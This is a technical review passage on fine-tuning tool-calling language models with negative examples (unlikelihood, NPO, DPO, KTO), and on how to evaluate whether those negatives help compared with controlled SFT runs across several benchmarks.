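Kovalenko and Redchych restrict both losses to the tokens that make a turn wrong. This span starts at the first token where the bad turn differs from the good one and stops before the longest ending that the two share. For the hotel call, the span covers only the day, because everything from the closing quotation mark onwards is the same in both turns. As an exception, if the bad turn stops where it should have made a call, the span is only the token that ends the turn.

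The rule works best for calls with one error. If the mutated call has both the wrong city (Bergen) and the wrong day (the 20th), the span from the city to the day also includes the parameter name `date`, the year and the month, which are correct. Unlikelihood training would penalize these correct tokens heavily, because the model assigns them a probability close to 1.

Each training step on a pair also includes the ordinary SFT loss on the good turn, which Kovalenko and Redchych call the *retain term*:

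```
L = L_retain + λ · L_negative,   with λ = 0.3
```

Half of the training batches contain no negatives. The DPO version compares whole turns, without the span, and puts the factor λ on the retain term. This is enough to remove the perverse incentive in the example. The combined loss starts at 0.800. It rises to 0.900 for the model that ends at 0.35 and 0.01, and falls to 0.600 for the model that ends at 0.95.

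### A first round that failed unnoticed

These definitions are the second version. Kovalenko and Redchych first trained their variants with three defects:

- **The span was too long.** It ran to the end of the turn, so training also suppressed the tag that closes a tool call and the token that ends the turn. Every good call needs both.
- **The scale was wrong.** They applied β = 0.1 to the average log-probability per token instead of the sum over the span.
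- **The reference was the wrong model.** They used the original model instead of the one they had already fine-tuned.

The error of scale matters because β determines when the penalty weakens. If log-probabilities are summed over a span of 20 tokens, NPO's weight on the span falls to 0.1 once the tokens are on average 1.5 nats less likely than under the reference. If they are averaged, the weight doesn't fall that far until the difference reaches 29 nats per token. Kovalenko and Redchych found that the loss kept lowering the spans' probability until they were about 30 nats per token below the reference, a reduction by a factor of roughly ten trillion per token.

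Averaging over tokens instead of summing also masked a second error, the use of the original model as the reference. SFT had already made the bad spans about 7 nats per token less likely than under that model. With averages, NPO's weight still started at 0.66, so training proceeded. Summed over 20 tokens, the difference is 140 nats, which would have cut the weight to about two millionths before training began. If Kovalenko and Redchych had corrected only the scale, the negatives would have had almost no effect.

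All the variants trained on negatives did worse than the control run. On the *hard split*, which has unfamiliar kinds of office task and distracting tools, they completed 36.6% to 78.6% of tasks, compared with 82.6% for the control. In a simulated shop with tools they had never seen, they completed 15.9% to 65.1%, compared with 80.3% for the control. Training with NPO led to output that broke down into repeated tokens in 48% of the hard-split tasks. Models trained with NPO or DPO left 29% to 68% of tool-call blocks unclosed, so a program could not tell where the call ended.

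A model that can't finish a call also gives a low probability to finished wrong calls, so the loss on the negatives fell to zero and the training curves didn't show the failure. It appeared only when the models wrote their own calls to carry out new tasks. Even after the corrections, none of the three objectives beat the control on unfamiliar tasks.

### Choosing a loss and checking it

For complete pairs, DPO with an SFT term is a good starting point, since the comparison shows the model which value should replace the wrong one and the SFT term counters displacement. KTO suits data in which right and wrong calls don't come in pairs, and the developer should then deliberately set λ⁺ above λ⁻. Unlikelihood is the gentler of the two direct penalties and suits a span of one or two tokens. NPO, the other penalty, requires more care in choosing β and the reference model, and Kovalenko and Redchych's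 results with it varied considerably between two random seeds.

The reference model should be the one this stage of training starts from. This allows a check before the first update, when the DPO loss must be 0.693 and the NPO loss with β = 0.1 must be 13.86. In the failed round, a span 7 nats per token below the reference would have given an NPO loss of about 8.1.

During training, the developer should plot the log-probabilities of correct and wrong calls separately, on held-out pairs, because the difference between them would not show displacement on its own. It also helps to have the model generate calls freely at least every few hundred steps, since Kovalenko and Redchych's whole second stage lasted only 300 steps.

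| Sign | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The first loss value is off | The reference is not the starting model |
| The loss falls and correct calls become less likely | Displacement, with too little weight on the SFT term |
| A value from neither call gains at the changed field | Displacement towards another mistake |
| Wrong spans sink by tens of nats per token | β applied to averages, or far too small |
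| Calls lack their closing tag, or tokens repeat | The penalty covers text that correct calls need |

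## Measuring what the negatives add to training on correct calls

Developers usually compare a model trained on mutated calls with the untrained model it came from. The difference combines the effects of learning the output format that the test expects, practising on many correct calls, and seeing the negatives. To find out what the negatives contributed, a developer has to keep everything else the same.

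Format alone can account for a large gain. When Yu and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 requests from BFCL without examples, it often failed to write calls that a program could parse, and it got 5.7% of them exactly right. With three examples in the prompt and no training, it got 61.6% right.

### The comparison that isolates the negatives

A fair test starts from one model that has already gone through SFT. One copy trains further on pairs of correct and mutated calls, and the control run trains for the same number of steps on the correct calls alone. Kovalenko and Redchych's study includes such a run, but most others report a different comparison:

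| The model trained on pairs, compared with | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| The untrained model | Format, practice on correct calls, and negatives |
| The SFT model it started from | Extra practice and negatives |
| The control run | The negatives |
| A model trained on its own failures instead | The choice of negatives |

For the same number of steps, DPO takes about twice as much computation as SFT, because each step processes twice as many calls. A developer with a fixed budget should also try a longer control run, which could cover about twice as many correct calls for the same money. The control run needs its own learning rate search, because a rate that works well for training on pairs may work poorly for SFT.

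Some of the test tools should be new to the model. A model trained on `search_hotels` may have memorised that "cheapest" goes with `price_asc`, which won't help with another company's hotel search. Yu and colleagues split their benchmark by service, using 57 for training and 24 others for testing. Fine-tuning on correct calls alone raised Qwen3-8B's share of exactly right calls on the 24 unseen services from 14.7% to 23.0%. *Trajectory2Task* (2026) also reports that small models improved in unfamiliar tool domains after fine-tuning on successful sequences of calls. A gain on new tools is therefore not evidence that the negatives helped unless the model from the control run is tested on the same tools.

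The test also has to be large enough. When two models attempt the same tasks, only the tasks on which exactly one of them succeeds can separate them. If these make up a share *d* of all tasks, and the true difference in accuracy is Δ, the number of tasks needed is roughly

```
n = 7.85 · d / Δ²
```

for the usual standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference). If the models disagree on 10% of tasks, a two-point difference takes about 2,000 tasks to detect and a one-point difference about 7,900.

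The formula accounts only for chance variation in which tasks are in the test. Retraining the same model with another random seed can also change the result. Yu and colleagues took their main figures from single runs, but they repeated one experiment with Qwen3-8B using several seeds. The gain from choosing among several candidate calls ranged from 3.4 to 10.2 points across those seeds.

### Scoring errors separately and over whole tasks

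A single accuracy figure can hide an increase in one type of error if another type decreases. For instance, training might make wrong dates rarer but needless calls more common. It is safer to report wrong values, wrong tools and needless calls separately, each as a share of all test requests.

RISE's critical-parameter accuracy counts only cases where the model chose the right tool, so it can fall even when the model gets more requests fully right. Suppose that before training, a model picks the right tool for 60 of 100 requests and fills in every value correctly for 48 of those 60, or 80%. After training, it picks the right tool for 90 requests and fills in every value correctly for 66 of those, or 73%. Its accuracy on values has fallen, but it gets 18 more requests fully right. The requests for which it used to pick the wrong tool may be harder, which would lower the percentage.

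A test can reveal needless calls only if some of its requests require no call. GPT-4o wrote RISE's requests to fit existing sequences of calls, so a test set drawn from them has a correct call for every request. It would not penalize a model that had learned to call tools when real users send messages that need no call, such as a simple "thanks".

Scores on single calls are also a poor predictor of performance on longer tasks. Cui and colleagues tested their models on requests from Seal-Tools that need several calls, giving the model the results of the earlier calls and asking for the next one. Their Qwen2.5 7B model scored 89.29 on single calls but 14.65 on these requests. Hammer 2, another team's fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5 7B, scored slightly lower on single calls, at 87.84, but higher on the multi-call requests, at 17.24.

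Even that test is easier than real use, because the model never has to deal with its earlier mistakes. If an agent searches for hotels on the wrong night, it may then make a perfectly formed call that books a room from the wrong list. A test that runs from the user's request to the final state of the calendar or booking system catches such errors.

### What exact matching rewards

Most of these studies score a call by comparing it with a reference call. Yu and colleagues report both *exact match* and *field-level F1*. Exact match counts a call as right only if every parameter matches. Field-level F1 gives partial credit for each matching parameter. If the hotel call has the wrong date and three correct values, it scores 0 by exact match and 0.75 by field-level F1. After SFT, Qwen3-8B scored 23.0 by exact match and 70.3 by F1 on the unseen services.

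Exact match is closer to what the user experiences, since a booking in the right city on the wrong night is still a wrong booking. F1 helps a developer see which fields cause errors, but a small improvement in dates alone would be hard to see in an F1 score averaged over many easy fields.

Both measures can reject calls that would have worked. One of Yu and colleagues' test requests is for performance data from a database, and the reference call lists three metrics in a single comma-separated text value. An exact comparison would reject a call that lists the same metrics in another order, even if the service ignores the order. Some benchmarks include alternatives in their references. BFCL, for example, accepts several values for some fields, and Yu and colleagues count any of them as correct.

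Exact matching can bias a comparison between models that were trained differently, even though it is equally strict with all of them. SFT on calls from the same source as the test teaches a model to write cities and dates the way the references do. Negatives that wrongly penalize harmless variants, such as "Oslo, Norway", may strengthen this habit, and exact matching then gives the model a higher score for it.

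A developer can check for this by sampling the mismatches from each model and asking people whether each call would have satisfied the user, without telling them which model wrote it. Where the tools allow it, running both calls and comparing the results takes less work.

### Tests that look for deviation

Feng and colleagues published INTENTEST at a conference under the new name *TAI3*. The method searches for requests that make an agent misread its user. It divides each parameter's possible values into classes and sorts the classes by whether the agent should carry out the request (valid), refuse or warn the user (invalid), or ask for missing information (incomplete). For a hotel search date, "19 January" would be valid, "31 February" invalid and "some time next month" incomplete.

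A language model writes a plain request for each class and then rewords it, keeping the meaning but making a mistake more likely. One successful tactic had the user hesitate between two options before choosing. Another split an amount of money across two sentences, so the agent had to add the two figures. A small model ranks the rewordings by how much difficulty it has recovering the intended call, and the agent receives up to five of the hardest.

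Feng and colleagues applied this to 80 tools with 233 parameters in finance, healthcare, smart homes, logistics and office work. The table shows the percentage of classes in which at least one request exposed an error, as our unweighted average over the five domains:

| Agent's model | Valid requests | Invalid requests | Incomplete requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.6 | 65.5 | 68.8 |
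| GPT-4o mini | 63.2 | 61.9 | 64.7 |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 62.4 | 53.7 | 59.9 |

These rates can't be read as error rates for ordinary use, because the attempts are deliberately hard and each class gets five of them. A model that fails each attempt independently with a probability of 23% would have an exposure rate of about 73%. Still, none of these models could reliably carry out a clear but awkwardly worded request.

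If a developer uses the method to compare a model trained on negatives with its control run, requests found by searching against only one of them will bias the comparison, because they will be unusually hard for that model. The developer could instead search against a third model and test the two compared models on the same requests, or run a separate search against each with the same budget.

In *ToolRobustBench*, Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026) instead disturb one part of the process at a time and record where the call first goes wrong. They tested seven models on simulated tools whose correct output never changes. The models succeeded on 97.9% of undisturbed tasks. The average fell to 77.3% when the user's request was indirect, incomplete, distracting or contradictory, to 91.8% when the tools had unfamiliar names or vague descriptions, and to 45.5% when the tool returned damaged or incomplete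 results. Averaged over all the disturbances, individual models scored between 66.4% and 76.6%.

Choosing the wrong tool was the original error in 89.9% of the failures on disturbed requests, and it often led to wrong arguments. The order of the checks probably raises this share somewhat, because the scorer checks the tool before the values and then traces later errors back to earlier ones. But a small experiment also supported the finding that tool choice was the main problem. GPT-5.4 mini solved 21 of 30 disturbed requests whether or not Zheng and colleagues told it to reason step by step about its parameters.

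RISE's mutations change parameter values, so they might do little for a model that misreads a confusing request and picks the wrong tool. Scoring tool choice and parameter values separately would show whether that is happening.

*ToolRobustBench* and *TAI3* score incomplete requests differently. Zheng and colleagues keep the original call as the correct answer even when the request has become vague or contradictory, while Feng and colleagues expect the agent to ask. A model that learned to ask more often would therefore tend to lose points on *ToolRobustBench* and gain them on *TAI3*, so a developer should decide which behaviour is right before choosing a test.

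### Grading calls by the difficulty of their parameters

Yu and colleagues' benchmark, ParamBench, concentrates on values. It tells the model which tool to call and asks only for the parameters. Its 1,022 examples come from 81 cloud-networking services, and a fixed rule sorts them into five levels according to the structure of the call:

| Level | Deepest nesting of the parameters | Fields that depend on another field | Values from earlier results |
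|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | None | None |
| 2 | Up to 1 layer | None | At most one, from the top layer of the result |
| 3 | Up to 2 layers | None | Any number |
| 4 | Up to 3 layers | At least one | Any number |
| 5 | All remaining cases | | |

The hotel search is at level 1. A booking that takes its hotel ID from a list of search results would be at level 2 or 3, depending on how deeply the ID is nested. The levels therefore track the errors that RISE's definition of critical parameters leaves out, but they reflect little of how hard a request is to understand. The hotel search is at the lowest level even though turning "cheapest" into `price_asc` takes some interpretation.

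The database request mentioned above shows what a hard example looks like. The user asks for data from 03:00 to 09:00 Beijing time, and the service expects Coordinated Universal Time, so the correct start is 19:00 on the previous day. A model that copies "03:00" into the call produces a valid time that is eight hours off. The database's ID has to come from an earlier call. (Yu and colleagues label this example level 5, although its parameters have no nesting and their own rule would put it at level 3 or 4.)

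SFT on correct calls brought Qwen3-8B to 85% on level 1 but left it close to zero on level 5. Yu and colleagues then added training examples without negatives. They trained a probe to predict from the model's internal state whether the next value would be right, let the model answer unlabelled requests, and kept only the answers that the probe rated highly. Averaged over five models and seven benchmarks, exact match was 19.7% for the untrained models, 51.6% after SFT, and 59.6% after training on the filtered answers.

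Some of the eight points between the last two figures come from having more examples. Yu and colleagues can separate this effect from the probe's because they also trained models on all the generated answers (53.9%) and on equally many answers chosen by the model's own confidence (44.2%). Work on mutated calls needs similar runs that change only the component being tested.

Filtered training and probe-guided selection among candidate calls together raised the SFT model's score by 12 points on the hardest examples. There were 52 of these in the test set, so the gain is about six more correct calls.

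### What DPO adds to SFT in RISE

Xiong and colleagues trained five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and tested them on a randomly chosen fifth of RISE's own data. They report average gains over the untrained models of 35.28 points in intent accuracy, 23.27 in critical-parameter accuracy and 27.28 in task completion. These figures match the results table, but the abstract lists 35.28 as the gain in task completion and 23.27 as the gain in intent accuracy.

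*Intent accuracy* is the share of cases in which the agent's actions follow the user's intent, judged by both the tools and the critical values. Task completion only requires the agent to finish without failing. The table also includes models after SFT alone and after DPO alone, so it can show where the gains came from. These are our averages over the five models, in percent:

| Measure | Untrained | DPO alone | SFT alone | SFT, then DPO | Added by DPO after SFT |
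|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent accuracy | 15.15 | 18.34 | 49.26 | 50.43 | 1.17 |
| Critical-parameter accuracy | 32.53 | 38.41 | 53.82 | 55.79 | 1.98 |
| Task completion | 62.38 | 62.78 | 88.46 | 89.66 | 1.20 |

SFT on correct calls accounts for about 97% of the gain in intent accuracy, 92% of the gain in critical-parameter accuracy and 96% of the gain in task completion. The DPO stage, the only one that uses mutated calls, added between one and two points. Xiong and colleagues credit much of the overall improvement to their modelling of critical parameters. That modelling may explain part of the gain from the correct examples, which they built with care, but the table shows that the negatives played a small role at most.

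The added points are probably not pure chance, because all five models improved on all three measures after DPO. But the differences for individual models are small. Of the table's 40 percentages for these models' task completion and intent accuracy, 33 correspond to a whole number of tasks out of 648, which suggests a test set of that size. If so, intent accuracy after DPO rose by 19 tasks for Llama 3.1 8B, eight for Qwen2.5 7B, five for Mistral 7B, and three each for DeepSeek 7B and Qwen3 8B. If a model's results before and after DPO differed on a tenth of the tasks, a net change of up to about 16 tasks could easily be luck. Xiong and colleagues report one figure per model, with no confidence intervals or results from other random seeds.

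The added points may also come from the extra training in the DPO stage rather than from the negatives, and there is no control run to separate the two. The pattern across measures is ambiguous, because extra training could explain the gains in both critical-parameter accuracy and tool choice. Critical-parameter accuracy, which the mutations target, gained the most of the three measures in the table. But the share of chosen tools that were correct also rose, by 1.6 points on average, although the mutations change values, not tools.

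The comparison between DPO without SFT and the untrained models is of limited use because the average gain depends on one model's doubtful starting score. DPO alone raised average intent accuracy by 3.2 points, but this gain came from Qwen3 8B, which rose from 8.33% to 24.38%. The other four models fell slightly on average. Qwen3 8B's starting score is doubtful because it is one of the four untrained scores that match Llama 3.1 8B's exactly. If the true score is higher, both the gain from DPO alone and the headline gain of 35.28 points are smaller. The comparison between SFT and DPO after SFT is unaffected because it doesn't use the untrained scores.

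The random split also makes this an easy test of generalization. If the test set has 648 tasks, about 2,600 remain for training. There are only 728 tools, and a task often uses several in sequence, so nearly every tool in the test set probably also appeared in training, with requests written by the same language model.

Xiong and colleagues did test their models on three other datasets:

| Dataset | What makes it hard | Gain in task completion | Gain in intent accuracy |
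|---|---|---|---|
| ToolBench | Many tools and long sequences of calls | 37.4 | 14.2 |
| ACEBench | Flawed instructions | 13.0 | 10.1 |
| DICE-Bench | Information scattered over a group conversation | 4.2 | 1.6 |

These gains, in points, are again over the untrained models. They show that RISE's training as a whole carries over to other data, but there is no result for SFT alone on any of the three. If SFT accounted for the same share of the gain in intent accuracy as it did on RISE's own data, the DPO stage would have contributed about half a point of the 14.2-point gain on ToolBench.

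Even after both stages, the models completed 89.66% of tasks but followed the user's intent in only 50.43%. Some of that gap reflects real deviation, though exact matching may also have rejected harmless variants. GPT-5 nano, which had no training on RISE's data, matched 57.13% of the critical values, slightly more than the average for the five fully trained models. Three of those five did better than GPT-5 nano.

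### HiTEC's gains without a control run

Cui and colleagues trained models with KTO on 12,000 samples and tested the results on five benchmarks with 1,252 queries in total. For the Qwen2.5 models, they compare their method with Hammer 2. The scores are averages of the F1 for tool names and parameters together:

| Model size (parameters) | Hammer 2 | HiTEC | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 53.53 | 64.74 | 11.21 |
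| 1.5 billion | 68.98 | 69.31 | 0.33 |
| 3 billion | 68.44 | 68.54 | 0.10 |
| 7 billion | 73.10 | 73.65 | 0.55 |

Only the smallest model has a clear lead over Hammer 2. If the F1 scores behave like simple accuracies, the choice of test queries alone gives each of the 7-billion-parameter averages a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the other three differences could easily be due to chance. Hammer 2 also comes from another team with its own training data and methods, so a lead over it might come from the negatives, from better correct calls or from some other difference in training.

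The Llama models are compared with their untrained originals, and the gains are larger. Llama 3 8B rose from 48.29 to 69.62 after training. But when Cui and colleagues put their error checklists into the prompt without any training, the model reached 65.52, so instructions alone must have been enough to fix many of its errors. The checklists helped Llama 3.1 8B much less, raising its score from 64.67 to 66.42, compared with 73.38 after training. Instructions therefore explain little of that model's gain from training, which could come from practice on correct calls just as easily as from the negatives.

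The paper's appendix has the comparison that comes closest to isolating the negatives. It sets HiTEC's two kinds of negatives beside models without HiTEC training. These are the scores on Seal-Tools for the two smallest models, with the average over all four sizes:

| Training | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | Average of four sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.90 | 37.34 | 50.53 |
| Correct calls and general errors | 77.57 | 68.99 | 78.96 |
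| Correct calls and errors from tool checklists | 88.18 | 89.75 | 89.18 |

A model whose score rises from 1.90 to 77.57 has mostly learned to write calls at all, which it could have learned from correct examples. No row gives results for training on the correct calls alone, so how much the negatives add is unknown.

The difference between the two trained rows shows that the choice of negatives matters, but not whether the errors from the tool checklists helped or the general errors did harm. There is some reason to suspect harm. With the general errors, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored lower than the 0.5-billion-parameter one, and did so again on Tool-Alpaca (28.97 against 31.71). A larger model from the same family would normally do better after the same training. On Seal-Tools, the 1.5-billion-parameter model also finished 18 points behind the Hammer 2 model of its size, which scored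 87.16. If SFT on the same correct calls would have brought it to a similar level, the general errors made the model worse, and the tool checklists mainly avoided that harm.

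## A controlled comparison of negative and positive training

Kovalenko and Redchych ran the control that RISE and HiTEC lack. They trained four copies of one model for the same number of additional steps, three with negative examples and one, the control, on correct actions alone. None of the three beat the control on unfamiliar kinds of task, and all three did much worse than the control in an unfamiliar domain.

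### Four copies of one model

Kovalenko and Redchych froze the 4 billion parameters of Qwen3-4B and trained an *adapter*, a set of small added matrices with 26 million parameters in total. They first fine-tuned it on 5,976 worked examples from their simulated office and 14,999 conversations from public tool-use datasets.

Each copy then trained from this adapter for 300 steps of 32 sequences. The control trained on more of the same mix. The other three split their training evenly between that mix and 7,580 pairs of good and bad turns, one each with unlikelihood, NPO and DPO, using the losses as corrected after the failed first round. The good turn in each pair also served as a correct example, so all four copies had the same amount of training on correct actions.

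Kovalenko and Redchych tested the copies on three sets of simulated tasks:

- **Familiar tasks (498).** These are the nine kinds of office request from training, with new data.
- **The hard split (775).** The office now also has six distracting tools from other domains. Besides the nine familiar kinds, there are eight new ones, such as replying to someone who never wrote or deleting one of two events with the same title.
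- **The shop (547).** Users look up prices, fill a cart, buy things, cancel orders and ask for refunds. None of the 17 tools shares a name or an argument with the office tools, and the training data contains no examples from the shop.

Each model attempted every task in two modes. In *program mode*, it could write several calls in one turn and feed the result of one into the next. In *stepwise mode*, it made one call per turn. The results below are for program mode unless otherwise noted.

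### Results against the control

The table gives the control's success rate in percent and the other copies' difference from it in points:

| Test set | Control | Unlikelihood | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 99.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0.0 |
| Hard split | 81.3 | −3.5 (−5.2 to −1.9) | −3.9 (−5.7 to −2.2) | −2.6 (−4.3 to −1.0) |
| Shop | 83.7 | −20.8 (−24.9 to −16.5) | −12.4 (−16.5 to −8.2) | −16.6 (−21.0 to −12.4) |

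The ranges are 95% intervals. They allow for chance in the choice of test tasks, but not for differences between training runs.

The control already solved nearly all of the familiar tasks, which left little room for improvement. In stepwise mode, unlikelihood training was harmful: it solved only 95.6% of these tasks, while the control solved all of them.

The hard split understates the losses on new kinds of task, because more than half of its kinds are familiar and all four copies still did well on those. Averaged over the eight new kinds alone, success was 59.4% for the control, 51.2% with unlikelihood, 53.7% with NPO and 54.3% with DPO. Six of the eight show where the copies differed, or failed to:

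| New kind of task | Control | Unlikelihood | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two contacts share a first name (two kinds) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The event does not exist | 100 | 59.6 | 74.5 | 85.1 |
| The sender never wrote | 17.0 | 2.1 | 6.4 | 25.5 |
| There are no open tasks | 100 | 100 | 97.9 | 74.5 |
| Two events share a title, and the date decides | 62.1 | 48.3 | 55.2 | 51.7 |

Neither the untrained model nor any trained copy ever asked which of two contacts with the same name the user meant. In one recorded example, a model takes the first match from the contact list. The pairs do penalize guessing, but in cases where the user leaves something out, such as the time of a meeting, and the good turn asks for it. When two contacts share a name, the user has given the name, and the model can discover the problem only from the contact list. Penalizing the guess also doesn't show the model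 what to ask instead.

The tasks in which two events have the same title are the most similar to the hotel search with the wrong date, because the agent has to use the date to pick the right event, then pass that event's ID to the deletion call. There was no sign that negatives helped on these tasks. The copies trained on negatives solved between two and four fewer than the control, though there are only 29 such tasks.

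### When a correct action resembles a penalized one

After training on pairs that penalize one-at-a-time calls, the unlikelihood copy successfully added several items to a cart 30% of the time, compared with 96% for the control. This is much worse than a loss of efficiency, since a model that added the items one by one could still have passed. The verifier records extra calls but doesn't fail a task for them.

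Telling the user that a product doesn't exist also resembles a penalized mistake. Success in these cases fell from 72% to 28% with unlikelihood and to 46% with NPO. The pairs penalize answering without looking anything up and refusing needlessly. "We don't stock that" is the right answer here, but it probably looks much like both mistakes to the model.

Some failures were unwanted changes rather than omissions. With unlikelihood training, the agent changed something it should have left alone in 20.7% of shop tasks, up from 5.9%.

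The unlikelihood loss may be one cause, though Kovalenko and Redchych did not test this. In a pair about batching, the penalized span can include field names and punctuation that correct calls also need, and the loss penalizes such predictable tokens most heavily. The other half of the training keeps correct calls likely in the office, but no examples do this for the shop.

*Gradient-Gated DPO* describes another possible cause. Once a rejected answer is very unlikely, pushing its probability down further teaches the model little and can also suppress similar answers. *Gradient-Gated DPO* therefore weakens the push when a rejected answer becomes that unlikely. This explanation fits NPO and DPO better than unlikelihood, which did the most damage in the shop even though its push on a token fades as the token becomes less likely.

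### More caution from DPO, more calls from unlikelihood

Training on the negatives did improve some behaviour. In the shop, the control paid, cancelled or refunded without the user's confirmation 24 times, compared with five times for the copy trained with DPO and 16 times for each of the other two copies. The DPO copy also never broke the confirmation, repetition or reading rules on the hard split.

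With this caution, the DPO copy took 19 fewer unconfirmed actions than the SFT copy, but it failed about 90 more of the 547 shop tasks. A shop owner might accept some failed tasks to prevent an unwanted payment, but the untrained model had a better balance of the two. It made seven unconfirmed calls and completed 74.4% of the tasks, compared with 67.1% for the DPO copy. SFT had made the model more successful and less careful in the shop, and DPO restored the care but reduced the success rate to below that of the untrained model.

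Unlikelihood training scored higher than the control on some parts of BFCL, by 2.2 points (0.8 to 3.6) on user-contributed requests that offer several functions and by 5.0 points (0.5 to 9.5) on ordinary multi-turn conversations. Part of the second gain may be luck, because the control had dropped four points below the SFT model on those conversations, and that drop could be due to chance. Unlikelihood training ended only about one point above the SFT model it started from.

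The DPO, unlikelihood and NPO copies also called tools more often than the control when they shouldn't have. Of the 240 BFCL requests where none of the offered functions fit, the control declined 186, the DPO copy 165, the unlikelihood copy 159 and the NPO copy 140. Calling tools more often improves results on requests that need a call and worsens them on requests that don't, so the gains don't show that the model got better at telling the two apart.

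### Separating refusals from the other mistakes

About 1,000 of the pairs teach the model not to refuse. Each takes a public conversation in which the right next step is a call, and the bad turn is a stock refusal such as "I don't have access to a tool that can do that". The rest come from the 17 classes of office mistake. Kovalenko and Redchych trained two more copies with unlikelihood, one without the refusal pairs and one with nothing else:

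| Pairs used with unlikelihood | Hard split | Shop | Irrelevance detection | BFCL, several turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 81.3 | 83.7 | 77.5 | 24.0 |
| All | 77.8 | 62.9 | 66.2 | 27.8 |
| All except refusals | 78.7 | 66.0 | 74.2 | 25.9 |
| Refusals only | 78.7 | 87.8 | 36.2 | 27.8 |

Removing the refusal pairs restored most of the lost irrelevance detection, but the shop score stayed 17.7 points below the control (13.4 to 21.9). The office pairs therefore account for nearly all of the drop in the shop score.

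Of the copies trained with negatives, only the one trained on refusal pairs alone beat the control in the shop, by 4.0 points (0.7 to 7.5). Twelve of the 13 kinds of shop task require calls, so a model that calls more readily has an advantage there. The same readiness lowered its score by 41.2 points on BFCL requests that no function fits.

This second ablation changes both the class of pairs the model trains on and how many pairs of that class it sees. Both runs lasted 300 steps, so the copy trained only on refusal pairs saw about seven and a half times as many refusal pairs as the copy trained on all the pairs. Its drop in irrelevance detection therefore exaggerates the effect of the refusal pairs in the main experiment.

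Kovalenko and Redchych attribute the losses to the 17 office classes. This explanation fits the shop results but not the hard split, where the copy trained only on refusals also finished 2.6 points below the control. Both ablations scored 78.7% in program mode and 77.5% in stepwise mode on that split. The match may be a coincidence or a copying error.

### Equal amounts of different practice

All four copies were trained on the same amount of correct material, but the mix differed. About 28% of the examples in the control's mix come from the simulated office, compared with 87% of the pairs. The three copies trained on negatives therefore received about twice as much office material as the control and correspondingly less of the public data, which has a greater variety of tools. This difference alone could have made them perform worse in a shop.

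The ablations don't rule out narrower training as a cause of the losses. For the copy that improved in the shop, all the good turns in the training pairs came from public data, while for the copies that got worse, most came from the office. But narrower training doesn't easily explain why the worst losses occurred in tasks that resemble a penalized mistake, so the negative examples probably caused some of the harm. To find out how much, a developer would need another control trained on only the good turns from the same pairs.

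### How far the result reaches

Kovalenko and Redchych repeated the control, unlikelihood and NPO runs with a second random seed. The two controls differed by about one point on each of the harder test sets. Unlikelihood again lost 3.5 points on the hard split, and it lost 16.8 in the shop. NPO was unstable. Its second run matched its control on the hard split, but scored 8.2 points lower in the shop than the first run and made 53 unconfirmed calls there instead of 16. DPO had only one run, and its fall from 24 unconfirmed calls to 5 needs a repeat before anyone relies on it, given how much NPO's count varied.

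The comparison of losses used only Qwen3-4B. Kovalenko and Redchych also fine-tuned three smaller models, but only on correct examples. Larger models may benefit more from negatives. *FinTrace* (Cao, Li et al., 2026) fine-tuned two Qwen3 models on financial research with tools, then applied DPO with the models' own inferior attempts as negatives. A language model graded the final answers from 1 to 5. DPO lowered the average grade of the 8-billion-parameter model from 2.52 to 2.35. It raised that of the 32-billion-parameter model from 1.93 to 2.71, mainly because the share of attempts that ended without an answer fell from 43.9% to 5.8%. The larger model had more to recover, since SFT had slightly lowered its grade. The DPO stage also used additional requests, and there was no control run, so the negatives may not account for the whole gain.

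The small adapter is less clearly a weakness. In *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* (2026), adapters of this type outperformed full fine-tuning by 3.5 to 7.6 points on all three tool-calling datasets tested with a 4-billion-parameter model. That comparison covers SFT, though, so an adapter might still limit what a model can learn from negative examples.

Three hundred steps may also be too few. If each pair counted as one of the 32 sequences in a step, the copies were trained on at most 4,800 of the 7,580 pairs. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured whether the negative part of each DPO update moved a chat model towards the answers it would give at the end of training. On prompts from outside the training data, the negative part moved the model away from those answers at first and towards them only later. A longer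 run could therefore affect unfamiliar tasks differently, though not necessarily for the better.

A study of code completion supports the main result with a larger model. Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains*, had stronger models write plausible but wrong versions of 100,000 code completions, for example by inventing a method name or adding a parameter that doesn't exist. They then trained on the same data in three ways: SFT on the correct completions alone, DPO on the pairs, and odds-ratio preference optimization (ORPO), which adds a comparison of the two completions to the SFT loss. The scores are exact matches, in percent, on a test of such errors:

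| Model size (parameters) | Untrained | SFT | ORPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 45.9 | 58.7 | 59.7 | 13.3 |
| 7 billion | 42.9 | 61.7 | 62.4 | 24.2 |

This SFT run used the correct halves of the same pairs, unlike Kovalenko and Redchych's control. Also using the wrong halves raised scores by at most a point, which could be chance with 1,950 test items. DPO failed largely because the models no longer stopped at the end of the gap they had to fill. Erfanian and colleagues ran DPO without an SFT term, so its failure is weak evidence about how DPO would perform with one.

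### What would reconcile EffectWorld with RISE

RISE's small gain from DPO and EffectWorld's losses come from different experiments:

| | RISE | EffectWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Models compared | Five, with 7 or 8 billion parameters | One, with 4 billion |
| Negatives | Wrong values of critical parameters | 18 classes of mistake |
| Comparison for the negatives | The SFT model before DPO | Equal further SFT |
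| Tools in that comparison | Mostly the same as in training | Familiar and unfamiliar |
| Measure of success | Match with the correct tools and values | Correct final state, answer and conduct |

The two sets of results don't directly contradict each other. RISE's gain was on familiar tools, where EffectWorld's control already scored so high that almost no gain was possible. EffectWorld's large losses were on unfamiliar tools, where Xiong and colleagues compared the fully trained models only with the untrained ones.

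EffectWorld also provides little evidence about wrong argument values, the kind of negative RISE uses. They make up one class of at most 400 pairs, or about 5% of the total. With random sampling, each copy would have seen only about 250 of them, and EffectWorld has no ablation with that class alone. Penalizing wrong values might be harmless or even useful, while penalties on wasteful calls and premature answers cause the damage.

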